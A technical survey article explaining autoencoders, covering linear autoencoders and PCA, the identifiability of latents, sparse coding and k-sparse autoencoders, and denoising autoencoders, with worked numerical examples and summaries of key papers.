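# Autoencoders as learned representations: sparse, denoising and variational variants and their use for interpretation

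## What an autoencoder is and what reconstruction alone can teach it, 1986 to 2006

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. It converts the input into an internal list of numbers, called the code, and reconstructs the input from it. People usually want the code itself, because it is a shorter or more legible description of the data that nobody had to design by hand. Engineers have built autoencoders since the 1980s to compress images, search document collections and prepare data for other programs. Since 2023, researchers have also trained them on the internal activity of language models, the networks behind chatbots, hoping to find out what those models represent.

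An autoencoder can reproduce its input equally well with many different codes. A few of these codes are well organised and most are jumbled, but nothing in the basic training procedure favours the well-organised ones. Much of the later work on autoencoders therefore adds constraints that narrow the choice.

### Units, layers and training

A neural network consists of many units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. If that function leaves the total unchanged, the unit is linear. The usual nonlinear function in the 1980s was the logistic or sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−a), which converts any total *a* to a value between 0 and 1. Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and a layer's list of outputs for one input is its activation vector. Layers between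 the input and the output are hidden layers.

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder *f* turns an input *x*, say the 784 brightness values of an image 28 pixels wide and 28 high, into a code *z* = *f*(*x*). The decoder *g* turns the code back into a reconstruction *g*(*z*). Each coordinate of the code is a latent. Training looks for weights that make the reconstruction error small on average over the data:

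L = average of ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

The double bars with the small 2 stand for the sum of the squared differences over all coordinates. A related measure, explained variance, is the share of the data's variance that the reconstruction reproduces.

The weights start out random. For each weight, gradient descent calculates how much the loss L would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many thousands of times. Back-propagation computes these effects on L by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network, from the error at the output to the weights of the first layer. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described the procedure in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*.

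An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, so nobody has to supply the right output for each training example. In the 1980s this was called auto-association. Kramer (1991), in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis Using Autoassociative Neural Networks*, traces the use of a narrow middle layer to a toy problem that David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski set in 1985. The inputs are M patterns of M bits, each with a single bit on, and the hidden layer has only log₂ M units. With eight patterns there are three hidden units, so the network has to learn something like binary numbering to reproduce all eight. In 1987 Garrison Cottrell, Paul Munro and David Zipser used the same design to compress grey-scale images.

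### The linear case finds a subspace

Such a network is easiest to understand when all its units are linear, and what it learns can then be compared with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. It describes each data point by its coordinates along the first k of these directions. No other linear summary with k numbers gives a smaller squared reconstruction error.

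A linear autoencoder for inputs with m dimensions has one encoder matrix W₁, with k rows and m columns, and one decoder matrix W₂, with m rows and k columns. If the columns of X are the data points, shifted so that they average zero, the loss up to a constant factor is

L(W₁, W₂) = ‖X − W₂W₁X‖²

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, showed that this loss reaches its minimum exactly when W₂W₁ projects the data onto the subspace spanned by the first k principal directions. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, from which the loss still decreases in some direction, so there are no worse local minima where training could get stuck.

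Suppose three measurements x₁, x₂ and x₃ average zero, are uncorrelated and have variances 4, 1 and 0.1. A network with two latents can keep only two of the three principal directions, and its error is the variance of the one it drops: 0.1 for x₃, 1 for x₂ or 4 for x₁. Dropping x₃ gives the minimum error and keeps 5/5.1, or 98 per cent, of the variance, while the other two choices are saddle points of the error.

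So the network should keep x₁ and x₂, and the obvious code is the pair (x₁, x₂). But the encoder could instead produce (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). The decoder can then recover x₁ as half the sum of the two latents and x₂ as half their difference, and the error is again exactly 0.1. The latents in the first code have variances 4 and 1 and are uncorrelated, whereas those in the second both have variance 5, their correlation is 0.6, and neither corresponds to a single measurement.

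The same move works with any invertible matrix G of size k by k. Replace the encoder W₁ by GW₁ and the decoder W₂ by W₂G⁻¹, and the two changes cancel:

(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁) = W₂W₁

The reconstruction of each input is unchanged, and so is the loss. Baldi and Hornik pointed out that the two matrices are therefore "never unique", and they expected gradient descent to arrive at a G that looks random. They suggested that this was why earlier experimenters had not noticed the connection with PCA, and why the hidden units in those experiments seemed to contribute about equally. The two latents in the second code above likewise have equal variance.

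Statisticians call a code identifiable if the data and the training objective together determine it, up to trivial changes such as reordering the latents or flipping a sign. In a linear autoencoder the subspace is identifiable, but the individual latents are not. Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, lists the practical advantages that PCA coordinates have over these latents. PCA coordinates are uncorrelated, ordered by importance and nested, so someone who has 16 of them and wants 8 can drop the last 8. With a plain linear autoencoder, cutting the code from 16 to 8 means training a new network.

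### What penalties on the weights can fix

Researchers often add an L2 penalty, λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²), to the loss, usually to keep the weights small. The penalty is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a constant λ. In *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) worked out how it affects the code.

In the three-measurement example, the code (x₁, x₂) needs two encoder weights of 1 and two decoder weights of 1, so the squares add up to 4. The code (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) needs four encoder weights of size 1 and four decoder weights of size ½, so the squares add up to 5 and the penalty favors the first code. If both latents of the second code are divided by √2, all the encoder and decoder weights have size 1/√2, and the squares add up to 4 again. This rescaled code is the first one rotated by 45 degrees and reflected, which leaves the penalty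 unchanged. Kunin and colleagues proved that, in general, the penalty reduces the freedom in choosing a code from all invertible matrices to rotations and reflections, and forces the encoder to be the transpose of the decoder.

The penalty also shrinks the reconstruction, and it shrinks weak directions more than strong ones. A direction with variance σ² comes back at a fraction 1 − λ/σ² of its size, and directions with a variance below λ vanish. With λ = 0.2 and a loss that averages over the data, the reconstruction keeps 95 per cent of x₁ and 80 per cent of x₂, but it would lose x₃ even if the network had a third latent. This uneven shrinkage is useful because it makes it possible to recover the principal directions from the decoder with a singular value decomposition, a routine factorisation that finds the perpendicular directions a matrix stretches and by how much.

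Plaut observed this before anyone could explain it. Plaut trained a linear autoencoder to compress images of handwritten digits from 784 numbers to 16, and found that the decoder's columns looked nothing like the principal directions, while its singular vectors matched them closely except for sign. Plaut's attempted proof was wrong, and Kunin and colleagues found in the code that training had included a routine L2 penalty, which the proof had left out.

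The axes still have to be calculated after training, because the latents themselves remain mixtures. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, removed the remaining freedom by penalising each latent's weights at a different rate. At the minimum, the least penalised latent carries the direction with the most variance, the next least penalised carries the second, and so on, so each latent is one principal direction with only its sign undetermined.

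The word "eventually" in the title of Bao and colleagues' paper refers to slow convergence. In the example, with a penalty of 0.1 on the first latent and 0.2 on the second, the total loss is 0.6575 if the first latent carries x₁ and 0.68 if the two are swapped, so the loss only weakly favours the correct arrangement. Bao and colleagues found that gradient descent reaches the right subspace quickly but then moves slowly towards the right rotation, because the loss is almost flat along the way. The problem gets worse as the code gets longer. They proposed a modified update rule that rotates the code explicitly and gets there much faster. Under ordinary gradient descent, the training loss hardly shows whether the latents have lined up. This is an uncomfortable result for anyone who wants to interpret latents, because even in the one setting where the right answer is known exactly, the reconstruction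 error gives almost no indication of whether the network has found it.

### Curved data

Linear networks can only describe flat structure. If the data lie along a curve, PCA needs more coordinates than the curve has. Kramer therefore added a hidden layer of sigmoid units on each side of the code, for three hidden layers in all. One nonlinear layer lets the encoder compute curved functions of the input, and the decoder needs another to undo them.

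Kramer's first test used 100 points on a circle, with y₁ = 0.8 sin θ and y₂ = 0.8 cos θ, so both measurements depended on a single quantity, the angle θ. With a code of one number, PCA left an error of 27.8. An autoencoder with sigmoid units but no additional layers did little better, at 26.4. Using four units in each additional layer reduced the error to 0.348, and using up to ten barely reduced it further.

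The latent in that network rose steadily with the angle around the circle, though not in proportion to it. This doesn't hurt reconstruction, because the decoder can learn to undo the rescaling. More generally, any invertible function can transform the latent without changing the reconstruction, provided the encoder is flexible enough to apply it and the decoder is flexible enough to undo it. In the linear case, only an invertible matrix could do this.

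In a second test, Kramer simulated 25 runs of a chemical reactor, with 100 measurements from each. Only the starting temperature and the concentration of an impurity varied between runs. A code of two numbers left an error of 1.32, compared with 25.7 for PCA. A plot of the two latents recognisably reproduced the layout of the 25 runs, with neighbouring runs still next to each other, so the network had found the right two-dimensional space without any information about the process. But the layout was rotated, and each latent mixed temperature and impurity concentration instead of representing one of them.

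The linear solution does not carry over to nonlinear autoencoders, and how to get ordered axes from them was still being researched 35 years after Kramer. In *PCAE*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that once the mapping is nonlinear, the unexplained variance no longer belongs to separate perpendicular directions, so a graded penalty cannot assign it to one latent after another. Their method adds two constraints. It requires distances between codes to match distances between data points, measured along the surface on which the data lie, and it penalizes variance more heavily in later latents than in earlier ones. Without the first constraint, the variance of a latent would have no geometric meaning.

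### Deep autoencoders in 2006

At the time, people could train autoencoders with at most about three hidden layers. In deeper networks, large starting weights led to poor solutions, and small ones made the gradients in the early layers so tiny that learning stalled. Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006) overcame this in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* by training one layer at a time before training the whole network.

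Their building block was the restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer network whose hidden units switch on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on the input. Training one goes as follows:

1. Show it an image, let the hidden units switch on or off, and record which pixels and hidden units are on together.
2. Let the hidden units generate an image of their own, update the hidden units from that image, and record the same pairings again.
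3. Strengthen each connection in proportion to how much more often its pair was on together for the real image than for the generated one.

Once the first machine is trained, its hidden activity becomes the training data for a second, and so on for each later machine. The stack then unfolds into an encoder and a mirror-image decoder, and back-propagation adjusts all the weights together to improve the reconstruction.

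For images of handwritten digits, the encoder's layers had 784, 1000, 500, 250 and 30 units. The average squared error on 10,000 new images was 3.00, compared with 13.87 for PCA with 30 components and 8.01 for a variant of PCA with logistic outputs. On artificial images of curves, each determined by six numbers, a six-number code reproduced the images almost perfectly. Without layer-by-layer initialization, the same deep network only learned to reproduce the average training image, however long it was trained.

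The result mainly concerns training. A shallow autoencoder could learn the curves without such preparation, and Hinton and Salakhutdinov report that the advantage of deep networks over shallow ones of equal size disappeared as the number of weights grew. The margin over PCA also depended on the data. For patches of faces, the squared pixel error was 126 for the autoencoder and 135 for PCA, although Hinton and Salakhutdinov write in their supplement that this measure understates how much better the autoencoder's faces looked.

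The smaller error also did not settle what the 30 numbers meant. The argument about the matrix G still applies because the code units in these networks were linear. Any invertible 30-by-30 matrix can be absorbed into the weights before the code, and its inverse into the weights after it, without changing the reconstruction. The researchers also compressed newswire stories to ten numbers each and looked for related stories by comparing the angles between codes. This worked clearly better than latent semantic analysis, a retrieval method based on PCA. But inserting a matrix G can change those angles without changing the reconstruction error, so the error alone did not determine them. They must have depended partly on the starting weights and the course of training.

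### Fewer latents than inputs, or more

All the codes so far have been undercomplete: they have fewer latents than the input has dimensions. This bottleneck forces the network to find the few dimensions that matter. It limits how much the code can hold but doesn't determine how the code arranges that information. Even with a bottleneck, Kramer warned, a network with too many units in the surrounding layers will fit the random variation in its training data along with the underlying pattern.

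An overcomplete code has more latents than the input has dimensions. Such a code can be useful because a photograph can show any of a great many kinds of thing, though only a handful at once, and a separate latent for each kind could easily require more latents than there are pixels. But a plain autoencoder with an overcomplete code can reconstruct its input perfectly without learning anything about the data. With three measurements and four latents, the encoder can copy x₁, x₂ and x₃ into three of the latents and leave the fourth at zero. The decoder can then copy them back with zero error for every possible input, including random noise. Hinton and Salakhutdinov used 1000 units for 784 pixels in their first hidden layer. They explained that this did no harm to a restricted Boltzmann machine, but that an autoencoder with that single hidden layer would simply copy the pixels.

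An autoencoder can be kept from simply copying its input if training includes a constraint besides good reconstruction. Training can limit how many latents are active for any one input, corrupt the input and train the network to recover the clean version, or make the code a probability distribution instead of a single point. These constraints produce very different codes. The central questions in the rest of the subject are which constraint produces which code, and when a code reveals something about the data that could not be learned from the reconstruction error.

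## Sparse codes, 1996 to 2013

Letting each input activate only a few latents can keep an overcomplete autoencoder from copying its input. Much of the early work on such sparse codes came from the study of vision. The first visual area of the mammalian cortex, V1, contains neurons called simple cells, which each respond to edges or bars at one place, angle and scale. Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, reported in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) that a code for photographs took the same form when training required only that it be accurate and sparse.

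### Learning a dictionary from photographs

Sparse coding describes an input x as a weighted sum of atoms. The atoms are the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary, and the weights form the code z, so the reconstruction is Dz. When the inputs are image patches, each atom is itself a small picture. Olshausen and Field looked for the dictionary and codes that minimise

E = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ S(zᵢ/σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, with a weight λ and a scaling constant σ. For S(u) they tried |u|, log(1 + u²) and −e^(−u²), which gave similar results. Each of these functions penalizes one large latent less than several medium ones with the same sum of squares. In a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), they also interpreted the penalty as a prior, an assumption made before seeing the image that most latents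 are near zero and a few are large.

Training alternates between two steps. The program first holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the code that minimises E for each patch. It then holds the codes fixed and moves every atom a small step towards the reconstruction error, in proportion to how active that atom's latent was. The program also has to control the length of the atoms. If an atom doubles in length, its latent can halve, which lowers the penalty without improving the code. Olshausen and Field therefore kept adjusting the lengths so that all latents had the same variance.

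Olshausen and Field trained 192 atoms on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American Northwest. They filtered the photographs first, partly because coarse variations in brightness would otherwise have dominated the squared error. The dictionary stopped changing much after about 400,000 patches. By then, nearly all the atoms were short edges or stripes, each confined to one part of the patch, and together they covered the range of positions, angles and scales. The reconstruction error was 10 per cent of the images' variance.

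The learned atoms also allowed sparser codes than the initial random atoms. With the same penalty, the entropy of a latent (roughly, the number of bits needed to record its value) fell from 4.6 bits to 4.0. Kurtosis, which is high when most values lie near zero and a few lie far out, rose from 7 to 20. It was already 7 with random atoms because the penalty makes codes somewhat sparse with any dictionary.

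PCA's components, by contrast, spread over the whole patch. PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, so it cannot detect edges. Its components look the same if the photographs are first scrambled in a way that destroys edges but preserves those correlations.

The match with V1 was good but not exact. The atoms covered an average range of 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2. Olshausen and Field concluded that accuracy and sparseness are enough to explain the main spatial properties of simple cells. That makes sparse coding a possible account of V1, but they acknowledged that other objectives might lead to similar atoms. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), they also predicted a departure from linearity. When atoms overlap, the code uses only those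 needed to represent the image, so a latent's response is not a purely linear function of the image. Simple cells show weak departures of this kind.

Nobody knows the true components of a photograph, so Olshausen and Field also tested the method on artificial images whose components they had chosen themselves. Each image was a sum of a few components, which were bright or dark pixels in one set, striped gratings in another, and overlapping wavelets in a third. Training started from random atoms and recovered the right components each time, even the overlapping ones. Researchers used this kind of test again about 25 years later for autoencoders trained on language models.

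### Why an L1 penalty selects one code

With an overcomplete dictionary, many codes can reconstruct the same input exactly. For example, a dictionary in the plane might have three atoms of length 1, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees: (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87). The point (1, 1.73) is twice the second atom, so one code for it is (0, 2, 0). But the second atom is also the sum of the other two, so (2, 0, 2) gives the same point, and so does (t, 2 − t, t) for any number t.

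The most direct measure of sparsity is L0, the number of nonzero latents. It is 1 for the first code, 2 for the second and 3 for most of the others. *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) notes that finding the code with the smallest L0 is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for large dictionaries. Greedy methods approximate that code by adding one atom at a time. Other methods replace L0 with L1, the sum of the latents' absolute values, which makes the search a convex problem, where every local minimum is a global minimum.

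In the example, the L1 penalty on the code (t, 2 − t, t) is 2 + t for t between 0 and 2, so it rises steadily from 2 for the single atom to 4 for the pair. A penalty on the squares of the latents instead spreads the activity over all three atoms, because it is 4 for the single atom but only 2.67 for (0.67, 1.33, 0.67).

The L1 penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active. Minimising ‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ| with λ = 0.2 gives a second latent of 1.9 instead of 2, so the right atom is active but its coefficient is too small.

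Sparsity does not always single out one code. The point (1.5, 0.87) is the sum of the first two atoms, but it is also twice the first plus the third, and twice the second minus the third. All three codes have an L0 of 2. Their L1 norms are 2, 3 and 3, so minimizing L1 selects the first code, which is wrong if the data came from one of the other two combinations.

### When data determine the dictionary

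The example assumes that the atoms are known. In practice the dictionary must also be learned from the data, which again raises the question of identifiability. Sparsity removes most of the freedom to mix latents that a linear autoencoder has. Suppose two independent latents are each active for 10 per cent of inputs. A latent that mixes them is active whenever either is, or for 19 per cent of inputs, so mixing makes the code less sparse.

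Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, turned this into a theorem. They assume that a true dictionary with m atoms generated the data, with at most k atoms active per sample, and that no two codes with at most k active latents produce the same input. The second assumption, which they call the spark condition, means that no atom in any group of 2k is a combination of the others. The three atoms in the plane satisfy it for k = 1 but not for k = 2, which is why the second point had several codes. If the condition holds and the samples are sufficiently many and varied, any dictionary with m atoms that reconstructs every sample from at most k of them matches the true one except for the order and scale of its atoms.

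The proof is short for k = 1, where each sample is a multiple of one true atom. A second dictionary must contain an atom parallel to each sample. Two true atoms cannot correspond to the same atom in the second dictionary, because they would then be parallel to each other. So the two dictionaries match atom for atom.

For larger k, the theorem requires a great deal of data. With 50 atoms and three active at a time, there are 19,600 possible combinations, and Hillar and Sommer's bound requires four random samples of each, or 78,400. A stricter version, in which one fixed set of codes must work for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition, requires more than a billion samples. This many samples is sufficient but probably far more than necessary in both cases. Aharon and colleagues had already tested the same combination of 50 atoms with three active, using random atoms in 20 dimensions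 and 1,500 signals. They counted an atom as found if a learned one pointed in almost exactly the same direction. Their method, K-SVD, which updates each atom together with the latents that use it, found more of the atoms than the two older methods they tried.

Theorems of this kind concern the best possible solution, and Hillar and Sommer leave open whether training will find it. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) gave the first efficient algorithm that they knew of with a recovery guarantee. The guarantee covers noiseless data and dictionaries with exactly as many atoms as dimensions, n. They proved that about n log n random samples determine the dictionary. The number can't be much smaller, because every atom has to appear in at least one sample.

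Their algorithm recovers one latent at a time. It finds the weighted sum of the input's coordinates with the smallest L1 norm over all the samples, under a constraint that rules out setting every weight to zero. Mixtures of latents are active more often and so tend to have a larger L1 norm, so the solution is likely to be a single true latent. The proof covers up to about √n active latents per sample, and methods of this type provably fail a little above that level. The proof also required roughly n² samples, but Adamczak (2016) proved in *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* that about n log n are enough for a version of the algorithm.

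These results show that sparsity can determine the individual latents. But they assume that the data are sparse combinations of a fixed set of atoms, and Hillar and Sommer's theorem compares only dictionaries with the same number of atoms. Someone who does not know how many atoms there are, or whether a true dictionary exists, cannot rely on these results.

Hillar and Sommer also warn against judging a dictionary by its appearance. When researchers compressed image patches with a random matrix and trained a dictionary on the result, the atoms looked like noise. But correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the familiar edges, which showed that the codes were right. Hillar and Sommer wanted to know how one brain area might recover a sparse code from another through relatively few nerve fibres. They also cite recordings from the hippocampus of moving rats, in which each electrode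 picks up many cells. Sparse dictionary learning separated these signals into components that were each active at one location.

### Replacing the search with an encoder

Sparse coding has a decoder, the dictionary, but no encoder, so every new input requires a new search for its code. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder that estimates the code in one pass, which is much faster but less exact.

A simple encoder measures how strongly the input (1, 1.73) overlaps with each of the three atoms and gets (1, 2, 1), although only the second atom is present. The search in sparse coding corrects this. Once the second latent is close to 2, it accounts for the input's overlap with the other two atoms, and their latents fall to zero. A one-pass encoder could instead subtract a threshold of 1 from each overlap and set negative results to zero. This gives (0, 1, 0), which is the right atom at half strength.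 But if the input is twice as strong, the overlaps are (2, 4, 2), and the same threshold leaves all three latents active.

An encoder can do better by learning from the results of the search. *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition* (Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun, 2010) trained an encoder to predict the optimal sparse codes while the dictionary was still being learned. The encoder was more than 100 times as fast as the fastest search algorithm, and its codes led to more accurate object recognition than the optimal codes, which minimise the sparse coding objective.

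Other researchers dropped the search entirely and added a penalty to an ordinary autoencoder. Andrew Ng of Stanford University described a common version in his lecture notes, *Sparse autoencoder*. The latents are sigmoid units, and ρ̂ⱼ is the average output of latent j over the training data. The penalty pulls every average towards a small target ρ, such as 0.05:

β Σⱼ [ρ log(ρ/ρ̂ⱼ) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ⱼ))]

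Each bracket is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares a latent that is on with probability ρ to one that is on with probability ρ̂ⱼ. It is zero when ρ̂ⱼ equals ρ and grows without limit as ρ̂ⱼ approaches 0 or 1. Ng trained 100 such latents on 10×10-pixel patches of natural images, and they too became edge detectors.

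The KL penalty controls how often each latent is active across many inputs, but not how many latents are active for one input. Suppose all 100 latents switch on fully for the same five images out of 100 and stay off for the rest. Each latent's average activation is exactly 0.05, so with a target of 0.05 the penalty is zero, but the codes for those five images are not sparse at all. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) gives a similar counterexample, in which the latents always have identical values, and distinguishes lifetime sparseness, which concerns one unit over many inputs, from population sparseness, which concerns many units for one input. Reconstruction error discourages such extreme cases, because the 95 images with identical codes would all get the same reconstruction, but it doesn't guarantee that each code is sparse.

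### Keeping only the k largest latents

Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, first circulated in 2013, imposed the limit on each input directly. Their autoencoder uses the same matrix W for encoding and decoding. One training step goes as follows:

1. Compute all the latents, z = Wᵀx + b.
2. Keep the k largest and set the rest to zero.
3. Reconstruct the input as Wz + b′ and measure the squared error.
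4. Adjust the weights by back-propagating the error through those k latents only.

Choosing the k largest activations is the only nonlinear operation. In the example with three atoms, k = 1 selects the second atom regardless of the input's strength, without requiring a threshold.

Makhzani and Frey proved that one pass finds the right atoms if the atoms overlap little enough. They measure overlap by the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms of length 1. For the atoms at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, μ is 0.5. Suppose an input is a sum of k atoms, with strengths between z_min and z_max. The overlap of any active atom with the input is at least z_min − kμz_max, because each other active atom can reduce it by at most μz_max. For an inactive atom, the overlap is at most kμz_max. The k largest overlaps therefore belong to the right atoms if

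kμ ≤ z_min / (2z_max)

This condition is very strict. With k = 25 and equal strengths, μ can be at most 0.02. Makhzani and Frey's network for handwritten digits had 1,000 atoms in 784 dimensions, and no set of that size can have a coherence below about 0.017. If the weakest active atom is only half as strong as the strongest, the limit falls to 0.01, which is impossible to meet. Makhzani and Frey argue that the learned dictionary must be incoherent enough because training succeeds, but a low reconstruction error only shows that the chosen atoms reproduce the input, not that they are the right ones. The theorem also covers only which atoms are active, not how strongly. For the sum of the first two atoms in the example, the encoder picks the correct pair but gives each a strength of 1.5 instead of 1.

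They also cite David Donoho and Michael Elad's 2003 result on when an input's sparsest code is unique, but leave out a factor of ½. The correct condition is k < ½(1 + 1/μ). For the three atoms, this allows only k = 1, which is consistent with the earlier example of a point with three different two-atom codes.

The choice of k, which the images themselves did not determine, changed what the latents represented. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network with 1,000 latents and k = 100 learned very small, local marks. With k = 40, each latent accounted for more of the image and represented a longer stroke. With k = 10, the latents were too global to divide the digits into parts.

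A small k also caused a training problem. Early in training, a few latents are selected for whole groups of images. Only selected latents are updated, which makes these few more likely to be selected again, while latents that are never selected stay unused. Makhzani and Frey called these unused hidden units "dead". The KL penalty discourages dead units because it grows very large when a latent is hardly ever active, but selecting the k largest does nothing to prevent them. They therefore started with k = 100, when almost every latent has a chance of selection, and lowered k steadily to its target, such as 15, over the first half of training.

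Earlier dictionary learning methods had the same problem with rarely used atoms. Aharon and colleagues replaced any such atom with the training signal that the dictionary reconstructed worst. Irofti compared several replacement rules in *The Effect of Atom Replacement Strategies on Dictionary Learning* and found that replacing unused atoms reduced the error significantly. Dead latents wasted much more compute once researchers began training top-k autoencoders on language models.

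In 2013, though, the main use for such codes was classification. Ng presented sparse autoencoders as an alternative to the features that specialists had spent years designing by hand for images, sound and text. Makhzani and Frey so judged their codes by how well a simple classifier could recognise digits from them. The classifier misclassified 7.20 per cent of test images from raw pixels, 1.95 per cent from the codes of an autoencoder trained on images with missing pixels, and 1.35 per cent from k-sparse codes at k = 25. The sparsest codes were again less useful, with an error of 2.10 per cent at k = 10. The best result came from training with 25 latents and keeping 75 at test time.

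The k-sparse autoencoder lost its advantage when it served only as a starting point and the whole network was then trained on labelled digits. Its error rate was 1.08 per cent with one hidden layer and 0.97 per cent with two. Autoencoders trained with dropout, which switches off a random half of the latents at each step, had error rates of 1.05 and 0.85 per cent.

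## Denoising autoencoders, from 2008

A sparse code prevents copying because a few active latents cannot hold an arbitrary input. A denoising autoencoder prevents it by training the network to produce each input from a damaged version of it. Yann LeCun and others trained networks to do this in 1987, as memories that could complete a damaged pattern. *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2008) used the same task to learn codes.

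### Repairing a damaged input

For each clean input x, the training program makes a randomly damaged copy x̃, encodes and decodes the copy, and compares the result with the original:

L = average of ‖x − g(f(x̃))‖²

The damage is different every time the same input comes up. After training, the encoder receives clean inputs.

Suppose the damage sets a random quarter of an image's 784 pixels to zero. A network that copies its input gets those 196 pixels wrong, except where they were already black, and adding latents doesn't help. To do better, it has to learn how pixel values are related so that it can infer the missing ones from the rest. The code can therefore be overcomplete. Vincent and colleagues tried several layer sizes and kept the one that classified held-out images best. For most tasks this was an overcomplete first layer, typically with 2,000 latents for 784 pixels.

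A longer study, *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2010), compared three kinds of damage. Gaussian noise adds to every pixel a random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Masking noise sets a random fraction of the pixels to zero. Salt-and-pepper noise sets a random fraction to black or white with equal probability.

The network learns from masking only if the inputs depend on each other. If three measurements are independent, two of them give no information about the third, so the best guess for a missing one is its average. The amount of masking also matters. If every pixel had an exact twin and the program masked one pixel at a time, the network would only need to learn to copy the twin. Masking a larger fraction often removes both pixels, so the network has to use wider patterns.

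### Data near a curved surface

Vincent and colleagues explain the method geometrically. An image of 784 pixels is a point in a space with 784 dimensions, but almost no points in that space look like digits. Those that do probably lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called a manifold. Slightly tilting a stroke moves the image along the surface, whereas random damage usually pushes it off, because most directions lead away from it. A network that repairs images must therefore learn where the surface is and how to move damaged images back to it.

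In the simple case of Kramer's circle, the network can detect and undo noise that pushes a point off the circle, but not noise that pushes it along the circle, because the result is another plausible point. The code therefore needs to record the position along the circle but can discard the distance from it. Vincent and colleagues suggest thinking of the code as a coordinate system for the surface.

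### What denoising changed in practice

In the 2010 study, Vincent and colleagues trained autoencoders on patches of 12 by 12 pixels from Olshausen and Field's photographs. With 50 latents, a plain autoencoder learned small local blobs. With 200 latents, more than the 144 pixels, its weights looked entirely random. An L2 penalty on the weights brought back some of the blobs, but none of the ten penalty strengths they tried produced anything more structured. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, the same network with 200 latents learned edge detectors like those from sparse coding. Salt-and-pepper noise also produced edge detectors, and masking 55 per cent of the pixels produced striped gratings.

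Networks trained with more noise tended to learn larger patterns. Vincent and colleagues trained several networks on handwritten digits from identical starting weights, with different amounts of masking. As the masking increased, a latent that had looked random often became a blob detector and then a stroke detector in the same place. When more pixels are missing, the network has to use information from a larger area.

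They then used the codes to prepare deep networks for classification. They trained three layers one after another, each to recover the clean output of the layer below from a corrupted copy, and then trained the whole network on labelled images. For comparison, they prepared similar networks with plain autoencoders and with the restricted Boltzmann machines that Hinton and Salakhutdinov had used. A classifier built from such machines is called a deep belief network. They also tested a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, directly on the pixels. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method misclassified. The denoising autoencoders used masking noise.

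| Task | SVM | Plain autoencoders | Deep belief network | Denoising autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits (MNIST) | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Rotated digits | 11.11 | 10.30 | 10.30 | 9.53 |
| Digits on image backgrounds | 22.61 | 23.00 | 16.31 | 16.68 |
| Rotated digits on image backgrounds (bg-img-rot) | 55.18 | 51.93 | 47.39 | 43.76 |
| Digits on random pixels (bg-rand) | 14.58 | 11.28 | 6.73 | 10.30 |

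Denoising helped most on bg-img-rot, the hardest task, but did clearly worse than the deep belief network on bg-rand, where every background pixel is random and independent of the others. Vincent and colleagues explain that a restricted Boltzmann machine already models this kind of noise, so its hidden units leave the background out. They tried to close the gap with salt-and-pepper noise and a loss that gave damaged pixels more weight, but this only reduced the error to 8.52 per cent.

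These error rates reflect both the codes and the later training on labels. Another experiment tested the codes alone by training SVMs on them before the network had seen any labels. On bg-img-rot, the error of a linear SVM fell from 63.53 per cent on raw pixels to 42.07 per cent on the third layer's code. The error of a more flexible SVM fell from 55.18 to 39.07 per cent, lower than that of the fully trained network. Codes from networks with random weights got worse from layer to layer, so the improvement came from what the denoising networks had learned.

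### The best reconstruction follows the density

For Gaussian noise, the best possible reconstruction has an exact formula. Suppose the network receives y = x + ε, where x is the clean input and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction. Many clean inputs could have produced the same y. The reconstruction with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is given y. This average is written E[x | y].

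Let p(x) be the probability density of the clean data. The density of the noisy data is then

p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, σ²I) dx

where N(y; x, σ²I) is a bell curve centred on x. Differentiating the bell curve with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y)/σ². Differentiating both sides and dividing by p_σ(y) therefore gives

∇ log p_σ(y) = (E[x | y] − y) / σ²

The left side is the score, the gradient of the log density, and it points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Rearranging gives

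E[x | y] = y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y)

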